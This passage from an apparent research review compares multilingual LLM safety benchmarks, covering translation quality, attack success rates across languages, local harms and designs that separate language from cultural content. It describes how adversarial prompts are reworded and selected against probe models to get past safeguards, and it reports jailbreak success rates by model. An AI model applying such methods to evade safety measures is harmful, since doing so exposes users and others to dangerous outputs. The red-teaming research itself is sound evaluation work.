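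M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts per language, which is too many for people to check one by one. Friedrich and colleagues translated each prompt with three dedicated translation systems, kept the version that scored highest on an automatic quality metric, and dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no version reached a minimum score. Google Translate supplied 67% of the final versions. Human raters gave a sample of them an average of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for an earlier version that relied on one family of systems.

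Smaller sets can rely more on people. Native speakers translated all of MultiJail, and a second group checked a sample, with a target pass rate above 97%. The XSafety team started with Google Translate and paid $3,000 for two rounds of professional proofreading, which changed 15.5% of the translations in the first round and 3.4% in the second. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CompositeHarm, a set in English and five Indian languages. Bilingual students corrected the output of a translation model for low-resource languages. Correction can greatly reduce errors in some languages. For the LinguaSafe benchmark, Mustafa and Wu report that refinement reduced the Bengali translation error rate from 71% to 12%.

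Translators also need a rule for names and institutions. The XSafety team removed prompts tied to China and let proofreaders adjust sentences that didn't convey the harm in the target culture. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues encouraged professional translators to replace American references with the closest local equivalents, such as Toussaint Louverture for George Washington in Haitian French. They don't know how many prompts the translators changed. RTP-LX therefore mixes translated and localised prompts, and a tester can't tell how much of a gap between languages comes from the new references.

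### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

A parallel prompt set is needed to tell whether a model fails on the same prompts in two languages. If a model gives safe answers to 97% of prompts in both English and German, it may fail on the same 3% in each language or on a completely different 3%, in which case the labels differ for 6% of prompts.

Friedrich and colleagues made this comparison for ten models. Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to between 95.5% and 97.8% of prompts in each of M-ALERT's five languages. If its failures had overlapped as much as possible, the labels would have matched across all five languages for about 98% of prompts, but they matched for 89.4%. The 100% target that Friedrich and colleagues argue for is probably too strict, because they let the models sample their answers at random, so two runs in English alone would also disagree on some prompts. A second English run would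 have shown how much of the mismatch was due to language.

Parallel prompts can also show which requests produce a gap. On M-ALERT, Llama 3.1 8B looked less safe in English (97.2% safe) than in German (99.0%). In the propaganda category, which includes requests for fake news articles, the scores were 55.1% and 96.5%. The overall score is the average of 32 category scores, so propaganda accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.8 points between the two languages. A developer who doesn't regard satirical fake news as harmful could reasonably exclude the category, which would remove most of the gap.

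### What each benchmark suits

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Prompts per language, and languages | Translation | Harm categories | Original grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | GPT-4 report and Anthropic red-teaming data | 315; English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Native speakers | 18, including theft, weapons and discrimination | GPT-4, on answers translated into English |
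| XSafety | Mostly a Chinese safety benchmark | 2,800; English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese, German | Google Translate, then professional proofreading | 14, including crime, insults, privacy and mental health | Mostly ChatGPT, on answers translated into English |
| M-ALERT | ALERT, an English benchmark | About 15,000; English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Best output of three systems | 32, in six groups | Llama-Guard-3 |
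| RTP-LX | RealToxicityPrompts, taken from Reddit | About 1,100; 28 languages | Professional localisation, plus 50 to 100 locally written prompts in languages other than English | 8, including insults, bias and violence | Human labels for the toxicity of the text |
| CompositeHarm | AttaQ and MM-SafetyBench, two English benchmarks | 280; English, Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada, Gujarati | Machine translation corrected by students | Several, including violence, fraud and misinformation | Llama 3.3 70B |

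MultiJail suits a first comparison across resource levels. It covers three languages at each of three levels, which Deng and colleagues defined by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1% of it. The set is small, so each prompt accounts for 0.32 percentage points of a language's ASR. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, DPO reduced Qwen 3 8B's ASR in Italian from 13.97% to 8.89% but raised it in Javanese from 19.68% to 23.17%. The increase in Javanese amounts to 11 prompts, which is weak evidence that tuning did harm there.

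XSafety has 200 prompts in every category, so it's better for testing which behaviours transfer among widely spoken languages. Some of its prompts don't request harmful help, such as the mental health messages from people in distress, for whom a bare refusal would be a bad answer. A tester studying refusals should therefore report results for the relevant categories rather than the overall score.

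M-ALERT has the most detailed categories and by far the most prompts. Its main limitation is its languages. Friedrich and colleagues chose five for which good translation systems and a capable judge existed, but transfer is also least in doubt for these languages.

RTP-LX suits studies of toxic text, such as the one by Li and colleagues, but it's a weak test of refusals. *SalamahBench* points out that many of the Reddit-derived prompts are conversational and only implicitly toxic, rather than explicit requests for harmful help. In tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, an 8B starting model with no working refusals gave unsafe answers to 74.71% of RefusEU's English prompts but only 8.03% of those in RTP-LX.

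This low starting rate can also reverse the conclusion about transfer. After English-only tuning, the model's ASR on RTP-LX fell from 8.03% to 0.48% in English and from 20.18% to 1.02% in German. The German drop is about 2.5 times the English drop, which would mean that English training helped German far more than English. On RefusEU, the same ratio was 0.60 for the 70B model.

The scorer may contribute to such differences in the starting rate. *Aya Model* (2024) tested Perspective API, the automatic toxicity scorer, on its own translations of non-toxic English prompts from the same source as RTP-LX. Perspective rated the prompts as toxic more often in some languages than in others. The paper also cites evidence that Perspective's scores for the same English text changed substantially between 2020 and 2023, so a tester should score the "before" and "after" answers at the same time.

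CompositeHarm is the only one of the five that includes Assamese, Marathi, Kannada or Gujarati, though researchers have to request it from the team. Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.7% in English to 6.1% in Hindi, 10.2% in Assamese, 10.4% in Marathi, 21.1% in Kannada and 22.0% in Gujarati. Shukla and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance from English. But Gujarati is fairly closely related to Hindi, so distance from English can't be the whole explanation.

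In their own figures, 56% of answers in English were neither refusals nor harmful, compared with 50% in Hindi and 56% in Gujarati. This contradicts their claim that such answers were much less common in English than in the Indian languages. The source prompts are a more likely cause than the language. Half come from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark for models that also take images, and these prompts mostly produced off-topic or invented answers. The set may therefore contain far fewer than 280 useful prompts.

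### Faults in MultiJail

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate MultiJail's translations from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of 945 pairs of English and translated prompts, 40 received a 1 or 2, and 66 more had notable problems. Together these are 11% of the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the original target of a 97% pass rate, although the first checkers may have used a looser standard. The audit had only one rater per language, so it could not measure agreement between raters.

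A bad translation can distort the gap in either direction. In one MultiJail prompt, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up. Answering that question is harmless, so a judge that sees only the translation and the answer will probably label the answer safe, which makes the model look safer in that language than it is. A judge that compares the answer with the English original, or treats anything other than a refusal as a failure, may label it unsafe and exaggerate the gap. If a prompt is unintelligible, the model probably won't engage with it, which lowers ASR.

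Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts that models handled much less safely in translation than expected. These six probably exaggerated the gap. The 40 poor translations could have added at most 4.2 points to the average ASR in the three languages, if every one had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. The real effect is surely smaller, but recent models give unsafe answers to only a few per cent of MultiJail prompts in many languages, so even a handful of bad translations can distort the results.

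Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to rate how harmful the requests were. It rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one from someone who wants to stop criminals from using their credit card. The exact number is uncertain because the ratings came from a model rather than from people. Deng and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each conversation in Anthropic's data, which may be how harmless questions got in.

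Harmless prompts can make the safety gap between languages look smaller. If a model gives 27 more unsafe answers in Thai than in English, all to the 270 harmful requests, the gap is 10 points on those requests but 8.6 points on the full set. Including harmless prompts also rewards over-refusal, because a model that refuses the credit card question scores at least as high as one that answers it well. If the judge treats every prompt as harmful, it may label the helpful answer unsafe, and tuning that makes the model refuse ordinary questions will then look like a safety improvement.

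The remedy for both faults is to remove the prompt from every language, even those where it reads well. If a tester removes a bad Bengali translation but keeps the Thai and English versions of the prompt, the tests in the three languages no longer contain the same prompts.

Translation errors don't seem to explain most of the gap, though. The native speakers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the safety of the answers, and two automatic measures of translation quality had correlations of 0.11 to 0.21. Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much harder each prompt was in a given language than expected from its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty. In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, and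 ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers outside English rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%.

The few poor translations could each have a large effect despite the weak correlation, because most of the ratings were good. On average, the extra difficulty of the prompts rated 1 or 2 was more than four times that of the prompts rated 4 or 5.

Some prompts caused unusually large gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. Five of the 12 also read differently in the other language, for example as less threatening or less specific. Zhang and colleagues treat these differences as a plausible but not established cause of the gaps. They didn't examine a comparison group of prompts with ordinary gaps, which might contain just as many American references.

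### Missing languages and harms

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The selection also favours well-resourced languages. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that only 7 of the 27 for safety focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 for general capabilities such as reasoning. Safety testing largely omits the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, as well as the Indigenous languages of the Americas.

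Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks use only the standard written form of each language. They leave out regional dialects and sentences that mix languages, which many people in India, Singapore and elsewhere write every day. Only five of the 27 measure over-refusal systematically.

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features, such as local harm categories and reporting by language. RTP-LX tied for the highest total, with 14 of 18 points, and MultiJail received 8. Small differences mean little, because a second rater who scored a sample of the benchmarks gave the same score only 51% of the time. The total is also a poor guide for a study of transfer, because several features measure local writing and local harms, which are sacrificed in a strictly parallel set so that every language has the same requests.

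Coverage of harms is uneven too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, benchmarks concentrate on toxicity, hate speech and child safety, and include little on advanced cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. M-ALERT has categories for biological, chemical and radioactive weapons, but only in its five European languages. Translating more prompts may not be an easy solution, because detailed test items in these fields can themselves contain dangerous information, and each new language exposes them to more translators and outside services.

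### When to use a translated set

Translated prompts are the right choice for testing whether a behaviour learned from English requests also appears with the same requests in another language, which is the central question in a before-and-after study of English-only tuning. Translated prompts work best for harms that mean much the same everywhere, such as instructions for violence, and for languages whose native speakers the tester can recruit to read every prompt.

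Translations still need to be checked when a benchmark compares answers from before and after tuning. If a mistranslation has made a request harmless, the answer will probably count as safe both times, so the prompt can't show any improvement. Enough such prompts in one language would make transfer to that language look weaker than it is. The tester should also translate a set of harmless requests in the same way, to measure over-refusal.

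Translated prompt sets are a poor choice for deciding whether a system is safe to offer in a particular country, because they leave out local harms that the writers of the source prompts didn't consider.

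## Choosing prompts written for local speakers

Translated prompt sets leave out some local harms, such as housing-deposit fraud in South Korea. Under a rental system called *jeonse*, a tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of paying monthly rent and gets it back at the end of the lease. Some criminals set out to steal these deposits. *XL-SafetyBench* points out that nobody would discover this scam by translating generic English prompts.

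English tuning data can teach a model to refuse requests for help with fraud in general. To find out whether the model also recognises jeonse fraud, a tester needs prompts about jeonse, preferably in the words a Korean speaker would use.

### Harms that depend on the place

Some local harms involve particular groups or products. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people.

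The same label can also cover different harms. *XL-SafetyBench* has a category on the abuse of migrant workers for both South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Korean prompts are about a permit system for foreign workers on farms and in small factories, while the Emirati ones are about the *kafala* system, in which a worker's legal status depends on a sponsor. A translated prompt about "migrant workers" would probably not address either system.

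The Frontier Model Forum adds that local infrastructure and criminal behaviour affect how dangerous an answer is. People in the same country sometimes disagree about what is acceptable. Thai law makes it a crime to insult the royal family but not to criticise it, though some Thais consider criticism inappropriate too.

### Global and local harms in the Aya set

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to collect such prompts. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts based on a list of categories. The resulting Aya red-teaming set has 7,419 prompts, roughly 800 to 1,000 per language, each with an English translation.

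The writers labelled each prompt as a global or a local harm. A global harm, such as self-harm, is one that people everywhere recognise as harmful. A local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand, because it targets a particular community or relies on local speech. For example, one Filipino prompt assumes that the Badjao, an Indigenous group that the Philippine school system has neglected, shouldn't receive an education.

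About a third of the prompts are local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. This range may reflect the writers' choices more than the languages. If a model handles local harms worse than other harms, the larger share of local prompts alone will make its overall score look worse in Filipino than in Arabic, so testers should report results for local and non-local prompts separately.

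Aakanksha and colleagues also used the set for one of the first experiments on multilingual preference tuning for safety. They took 100 prompts in each of six languages, had a model produce variations, and had GPT-4 rank pairs of answers. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using training data in which about 15% of the examples concerned safety. The table shows the share of harmful answers on prompts held back for testing. The starting rates are calculated from the reductions reported in the paper.

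| Safety prompts used in tuning | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms alone removed 59% of harmful answers to local prompts, so much of what the model learned carried over to harms it had not seen. Training on local harms alone worked even better, including on global prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues found this surprising, and it may not hold in general. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the three mixes differed by less than 2 points on either kind of prompt.

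They also conclude that global harms are slightly easier to reduce, since training on both kinds cut harmful answers by 64% on global prompts and 60% on local ones. But the tuned model still gave harmful answers more often to global prompts than to local ones. The starting model had also looked safer on local prompts, which could mean that it was safer or that GPT-4, the judge, missed some local harms. On a sample of the starting model's answers, GPT-4 labelled 30.8% harmful, while native speakers labelled 56.7% harmful. The published comparison combines global and local prompts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 missed more of the local harms.

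The tuning data covered all six test languages, so the experiment tests transfer between kinds of harm rather than between languages.

### Collecting text that people have already written

Paying people to write prompts is slow. Another option is to collect harmful text from the web, as Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) did for part of *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark of about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian and Malay, which earlier safety benchmarks had largely ignored. It combines translated prompts, localised prompts and native text from forums, social media and other online sources.

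Both the native and the localised parts have a weakness. The native text was filtered by two safety classifiers, and only text they flagged as harmful was kept. Insults that the classifiers missed could easily have been lost, although such insults are a large part of the reason for collecting native text. For the localised part, a language model adapted names, currencies and references, and human reviewers corrected the results, reducing the error rate in Malay from 36% to 3%. However, the instructions allowed a localised prompt to become more harmful than its English original but never less, so the localised prompts may be somewhat harsher.

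Ning and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Their vulnerability score (lower is better) combines the rate of unsafe answers with results from a multiple-choice task in which the model must identify unsafe prompts. The score is therefore not an ASR, since part of it measures whether a model recognises unsafe prompts rather than how it responds to them. The table shows seven of the 12 languages. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

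| Language | Resource level | Average of nine models | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 24.9 | 34.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Vietnamese | High | 25.8 | 34.1 | 18.7 | 6.1 |
| Chinese | High | 29.1 | 36.4 | 27.6 | 23.5 |
| Thai | Medium | 28.8 | 38.7 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| Hungarian | Medium | 31.2 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 28.3 |
| Malay | Low | 27.9 | 33.0 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
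| Bengali | Low | 32.7 | 47.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 |

English has the best average, but it was the best language for only four of the nine models. Ning and colleagues nonetheless write that most models did significantly better in English than in other languages. The order of the other languages doesn't closely follow their resource levels, since Malay has a better average than Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's excellent scores in Thai came with a high rate of over-refusal.

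Unfortunately, the paper doesn't break the results down by source. Comparing translated, localised and native prompts in the same language would show how much the source affects the score.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model continues prompts with toxic text. Its 425,000 prompts, in 17 languages, all come from existing web pages. Ning and colleagues cite its finding that translated prompts elicit significantly less toxicity than prompts originally written in the language. A tester who compared natural English prompts with translated Hindi ones could therefore underestimate the model's toxicity in Hindi.

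The set's size makes it useful for detecting small changes after tuning. But its prompts are not parallel, and the only common measure of how provocative they are is a Perspective API score, which is uneven across languages. In the *Aya Model* test described above, scores were inflated for German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. A Korean prompt and an English prompt with the same score may therefore not be equally toxic.

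### Regional benchmarks

Regional teams can go into more detail about local harms. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, cover Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Their benchmark mainly tests safety filters, which label prompts and answers as safe or harmful, rather than the chat models themselves. It has three parts:

- The general part has 600 prompts from English benchmarks, which the team translated into all seven languages.
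- For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them, both in their own language and in English.
- The content-generation part starts from lists of things people should not do in each country. Its prompts ask a model to encourage, explain or misrepresent those things.

Four annotators labelled each item in the third part. Items without a clear majority received the label "sensitive". Annotators disagreed more about this local material than about the general prompts.

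The 20 or so filters scored only 5 to 6 points out of 100 lower in the regional languages than in English in each part. They also did well on the in-the-wild prompts, so mentioning a local festival or politician doesn't seem to cause errors when the intent is clear. But they scored about 36 points lower on the content-generation prompts than on the general ones. The drop was almost the same in English, which suggests that the filters lacked knowledge of the region and not just of its languages.

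The 36-point drop probably overstates the problem, because the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common harmful items are. A filter that guesses at random scores about 50 if half the items are harmful and about 20 if a fifth are. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe, and the content-generation part has more of them, which leaves fewer harmful prompts. For answers, they counted sensitive items as harmful, and the drop was 21 points.

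Lemofouet and colleagues list several regional sets, including IndoSafety for Indonesian and regional varieties, Qorgau for Kazakh and Russian, and UbuntuGuard, which they describe as the first policy-based African safety benchmark.

### How XL-SafetyBench builds its prompts

*XL-SafetyBench*, from May 2026, applies one procedure to ten countries, each with one language. Language models draft the material and native speakers select from it. Most of the benchmark consists of adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. The team produced them for each country as follows:

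1. The team set five broad categories of harm, such as criminal activities and political misinformation. Each has five subcategories that all countries share, such as online drug trafficking.
2. A language model with web search proposed further subcategories specific to the country, and another model checked them. Two native speakers rated the survivors, and the five best in each category went into the benchmark. With the shared ones, this makes 50 subcategories per country.
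3. A model drafted 16 requests for each subcategory in the local language. Another model chose the best four, and the two native speakers narrowed these down to three, which gives 150 requests.
4. An automated system reworded each request in three ways, keeping one version that had worked on each of three "probe" models. The final set has 450 adversarial prompts.

The second part of the benchmark tests whether models notice local taboos. For each country, the two native speakers selected 20 taboos from machine-written candidates, then five scenarios for each taboo, making 100 scenarios. In Türkiye, for example, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. In a scenario based on this taboo, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw bread away. A good answer helps with the task and points out the problem.

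The native speakers had all lived in their country for at least 15 years, and they rejected anything that sounded unnatural or didn't fit its category. But they were choosing from a list that models had generated, so a harm missing from that list could not get into the benchmark, however familiar it was to people in the country. They also all had university degrees, and half were co-authors of the paper.

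### Results by country

The team tested ten leading models current in spring 2026. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on the adversarial prompts and the average share of relevant answers that flagged the taboo in a scenario.

| Country and language | ASR | Taboos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Arabic | 57.0% | 44.1% |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| Spain, Spanish | 48.3% | 47.2% |
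| Japan, Japanese | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Germany, German | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| France, French | 43.6% | 46.1% |
| India, Hindi | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| United States, English | 34.5% | 69.5% |

The models did best on both tests for the United States. Otherwise, ASR wasn't consistently lower in languages with more resources, as models were safer in Turkish and Indonesian than in Spanish, German or French. General ability in the language doesn't explain the order either. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ten models averaged 84.4% in Korean and 84.5% in Turkish, but their ASR was almost 14 points higher in Korean.

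The differences between models were much larger than those between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average ASR of 2.8%, while Mistral Large 3 averaged 98.8%. Mistral's rates ranged only from 96.7% to 100%, and a model that fails on nearly everything is of little use for measuring language gaps. The order of the countries also depended on the model. The UAE had the highest ASR of the ten countries for GPT-5.4 (63.8%) but the lowest for Llama 4 Maverick (68.7%). The team also tested 27 models made for particular countries, and some of these models had a low ASR partly because they didn't engage with the prompts.

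Country-specific harms were barely harder for the ten leading models than shared ones, with an average ASR of 45.3% against 44.2%. The prompts in the shared subcategories also contain local details, such as the name of a local bank or messaging app, so comparing the two kinds of prompt doesn't show how much local content matters or how the models would have done on plain translations.

### Knowing a taboo and noticing it

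The taboo scenarios produced a clearer result. The ten models flagged the problem in 83.2% of short, direct questions about a user's plan to break a taboo, but in only 49.9% of the scenarios, where the plan was a detail in a larger task. Every model did worse on the scenarios, though by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 fell from 84.9% to 64.4%, while Grok 4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%.

A benchmark that asks about customs only through direct questions would therefore miss most of the difference between these two models. The scenarios are also longer and set a different kind of task, which may explain part of the drop, along with the detail being easy to overlook. Models did worst on symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers or unsuitable gifts, and flagged only 31.5% of them. They did better on local laws, at 56.3%, perhaps because more people write about laws explicitly.

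It's less clear what we can learn about preference tuning from these scores. Models with higher scores on the general knowledge test also flagged many more taboos, with a correlation of 0.84 across all combinations of model and language. Most of this correlation reflects differences between models, since it fell to 0.23 after the team removed the average for each model and language. To attribute cultural awareness to tuning, a researcher would have to run the scenarios on a model before and after tuning.

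### Why local prompts are hard to compare

On *XL-SafetyBench*, average ASR is 22.5 points higher in the UAE than in the United States. The models may have weaker safeguards in Arabic, the UAE prompts may be harder, or the models may know too little about Emirati institutions to recognise the harm. The two countries have no prompts in common, so the scores can't separate these explanations. Every benchmark in this section has this limitation to some extent because it uses local prompts.

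The native speakers' ratings don't solve the problem. Each pair of raters scored prompts only for their own country, so a 4 out of 5 from the Emirati raters may not mean the same as a 4 from the American ones. For adversarial topics and requests, the ratings also measured how specific the prompts were to the country rather than how hard they were to refuse.

Every adversarial prompt had already worked on at least one of the probe models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the prompts may be especially effective against other models from OpenAI and Google. That could make Claude look safer by comparison, but it wouldn't explain the very high rates for Llama and Mistral, whose developers made none of the probe models.

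The selection could also hide language gaps. By design, the probe models failed on the selected prompts in every country. If their safeguards were weaker in Arabic than in English, a milder rewording would have been enough to make them fail in Arabic, and the English set would contain tougher prompts. Newer models with the same weakness in Arabic would then show a smaller gap than they really have. The paper acknowledges that this selection may affect models differently, but doesn't measure the effect.

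The difficulty of local prompts matters less in a before-and-after study, which can show, for instance, whether English tuning reduced unsafe answers about jeonse at all. But difficulty can still distort a comparison of the size of the reductions across languages. Tuning may remove fewer unsafe answers in Korean because it transfers poorly, or because the Korean set contains more prompts that would be difficult in any language.

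### Shared categories and anchor prompts

Benchmarks can recover some comparability by keeping part of the test the same everywhere.

| Benchmark | Local material | What stays the same across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya red-teaming | Prompts by native speakers | List of harm categories, plus a separate translated set |
| LinguaSafe | Native web text and localised prompts | Harm categories and four levels of severity |
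| PolygloToxicityPrompts | Native web text | Only the automatic scorer |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | Prompts on local topics and taboos | 600 translated prompts |
| XL-SafetyBench | All prompts and scenarios | Half of the harm subcategories and the number of prompts in each |

Shared categories can keep the mix of prompt topics from distorting comparisons between countries. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the average ASR was 47.6% for hate and discrimination but 40.7% for self-harm and dangerous advice, so models would look less safe in a country with mostly hate prompts than in one with mostly self-harm prompts. The benchmark prevents this by using equal numbers of prompts in each category for every country. Matching categories doesn't ensure that a fraud prompt from Japan is as difficult as one from France. Severity labels like those in LinguaSafe help a little more, provided that annotators apply them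 the same way in each language.

Anchor prompts, which are translated into every language and used alongside the local ones, provide a stronger link. Exam boards similarly repeat a few questions in two versions of an exam to find out whether one version was harder. Aakanksha and colleagues added translations of their English prompts for this purpose, because their writers might have differed in how harmful they made the prompts.

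Suppose a model has an ASR of 10% on the local prompts in English and 25% on those in Swahili. If its ASR on the anchors is 10% in both languages, it seems to handle familiar requests equally well, and the 15-point gap must have something to do with the content of the Swahili prompts. If the anchors show a gap of 15 points too, a general weakness in Swahili would be enough to explain the result. (These numbers are invented.)

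In the Aya experiment, tuning removed 79.0% of harmful answers in Arabic but only 32.1% in French, and harmful answers to local French prompts increased. Those figures come from the native prompts, so French may have improved less because the French writers produced harder prompts. For the translated set, the paper reports an average reduction of 54.7% across all six languages. A breakdown by language would show whether French still lagged when every language had the same requests.

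Anchors need careful translation, and there must be enough of them, because with 100 anchors a 5-point gap is only five answers. Testers also can't use them to explain a gap that appears only on the local prompts. In the first Swahili example, the model might lack local knowledge, or the Swahili writers might have written more difficult requests. To tell which, testers need to control the content more closely, for example by pairing a translated and a localised version of each request.

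## Varying language and local content separately

A localised prompt differs from its English original in both language and references. In a hypothetical example, a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of English requests that mention American institutions and to 20% of Swahili versions that mention Kenyan ones. The model may be weak in Swahili, know too little about Kenya, or handle either change alone but not both together. Any of these could produce the 15-point gap, but the remedies probably differ. Tuning on translated pairs might help a model that is weak in Swahili, while a model that doesn't recognise a Kenyan scam needs training data about Kenya.

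### The two-by-two design

Testers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They prepare four versions of each request, pairing each of two languages with each of two sets of local references, and keep the harmful intent the same. The table shows invented scores for English and Korean, where a higher score means more harmful answers.

| Language of the prompt | US references | Korean references |
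|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 34 |
| Korean | 28 | 27 |

The language effect is the change in score when only the language changes. Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 12 points with US references and by 7 with Korean ones, an average of 9.5. The content effect is the change when only the references change. Switching from US to Korean references lowers the score by 6 points in English and by 1 in Korean, an average of 3.5. The two averages always add up to the difference between the English original and the localised Korean version, which is 13 points here.

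The interaction measures how much the language effect depends on the content. If $S$ is the score for each version,

$$\text{interaction} = (S_{\text{en,US}} - S_{\text{ko,US}}) - (S_{\text{en,KR}} - S_{\text{ko,KR}})$$

In the example, the difference is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Someone who tested only translated prompts would expect Korean to lower the score by 12 points for requests about Korean institutions too, but the actual drop is only 7. The calculation has the same form as the difference-in-differences in a tuning study.

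These effects describe a finished model, so to study transfer, a tester would run all four versions before and after tuning. English-only tuning might cut ASR by 40 points in English but only 20 in Korean, whichever institutions the prompts mention. That would point to weak transfer between languages. If, in both languages, it instead cut ASR by 40 points for US references but only 20 for Korean ones, the tuning would have generalised only partly to Korean content, and English speakers asking about Korea would also be less protected.

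### Four versions of the same request

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) applied the two-by-two design to 14 finished models. The data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute released the benchmark in May 2026. It has 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information. The prompts are adversarial, and each has a harmless counterpart for measuring over-refusal.

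Only 670 of the tasks have all four versions. The other 565 contain nothing tied to a particular country, so they exist only in English and Korean. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes for each task with local references. They looked for Korean equivalents with a similar role and scale, such as a Korean test site to replace a US one.

The benchmark uses a severity-weighted score instead of ASR. Each prompt comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions, six on average, about whether the answer contains a specific kind of harmful content. A question has a weight of 1 if the content is generic, 2 if it would help someone past a practical obstacle and 3 if it could directly enable severe harm. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores

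$$r = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains that content and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a prompt has three questions, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and an answer contains the first two kinds of content. It scores 3 out of a possible 6, or 50. ASR would treat this answer the same as one that contained all three.

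A model's risk score is its average over the tasks, so a 10-point drop may mean that the model complied just as often but gave less harmful detail, rather than that it complied with 10% fewer requests. Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which counts an answer as harmful if any question gets a yes, and Korean still scored as safer.

### What changed with Korean and Korean references

Switching to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and switching to Korean references lowered it by about 4, although Lee and colleagues had expected Korean references to make models less safe. The language effect varied widely. Mistral Large 3's score fell by 28 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 did not become safer in Korean. Korean references produced lower scores than US ones for all 14 models in English and for 11 of them in Korean.

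The language effect is averaged over the 565 tasks without local references and the content effect over the 670 tasks with them, so the paper's statement that language mattered about 2.5 times as much as content is only a rough comparison. The paper's formula for the content effect also averages over both languages, but its results section describes a comparison in English only.

A small average change can hide large changes in both directions. Lee and colleagues examined 1,824 cases in which switching the references changed whether a model's answer was safe. Korean references made the answer safer in 59% of them and less safe in 41%. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered a request about acquiring an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing local law. Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with smuggling from Mexico to the United States but helped with smuggling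 from China to Korea.

The gun example also shows why the content effect is hard to interpret. South Korea has much stricter gun laws than Texas, so a model could reasonably treat the request about Incheon as more serious.

With 14 models, one or two interactions could look statistically significant by chance, so the team used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Two interactions remained significant, both for models made in Korea, at 7.7 points for K-EXAONE and 7.0 for Kanana 2. For these models, using Korean lowered risk much less when the prompt was about Korean institutions. Testing only translated prompts would have overstated how much safer they are in Korean for requests with local content.

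The other two Korean models did not show this pattern, so it isn't a general property of models made in Korea. The paper's introduction says that local content can either weaken or strengthen the effect of language, but no model showed a statistically significant increase in that effect.

### Why the Korean result may not generalise

The prompts probably explain much of this. Experts had refined them by repeatedly testing them on models from US companies, and wording that works in English may be less effective in translation. When the team reduced the prompts to plain requests, the average language effect shrank to about 1 point.

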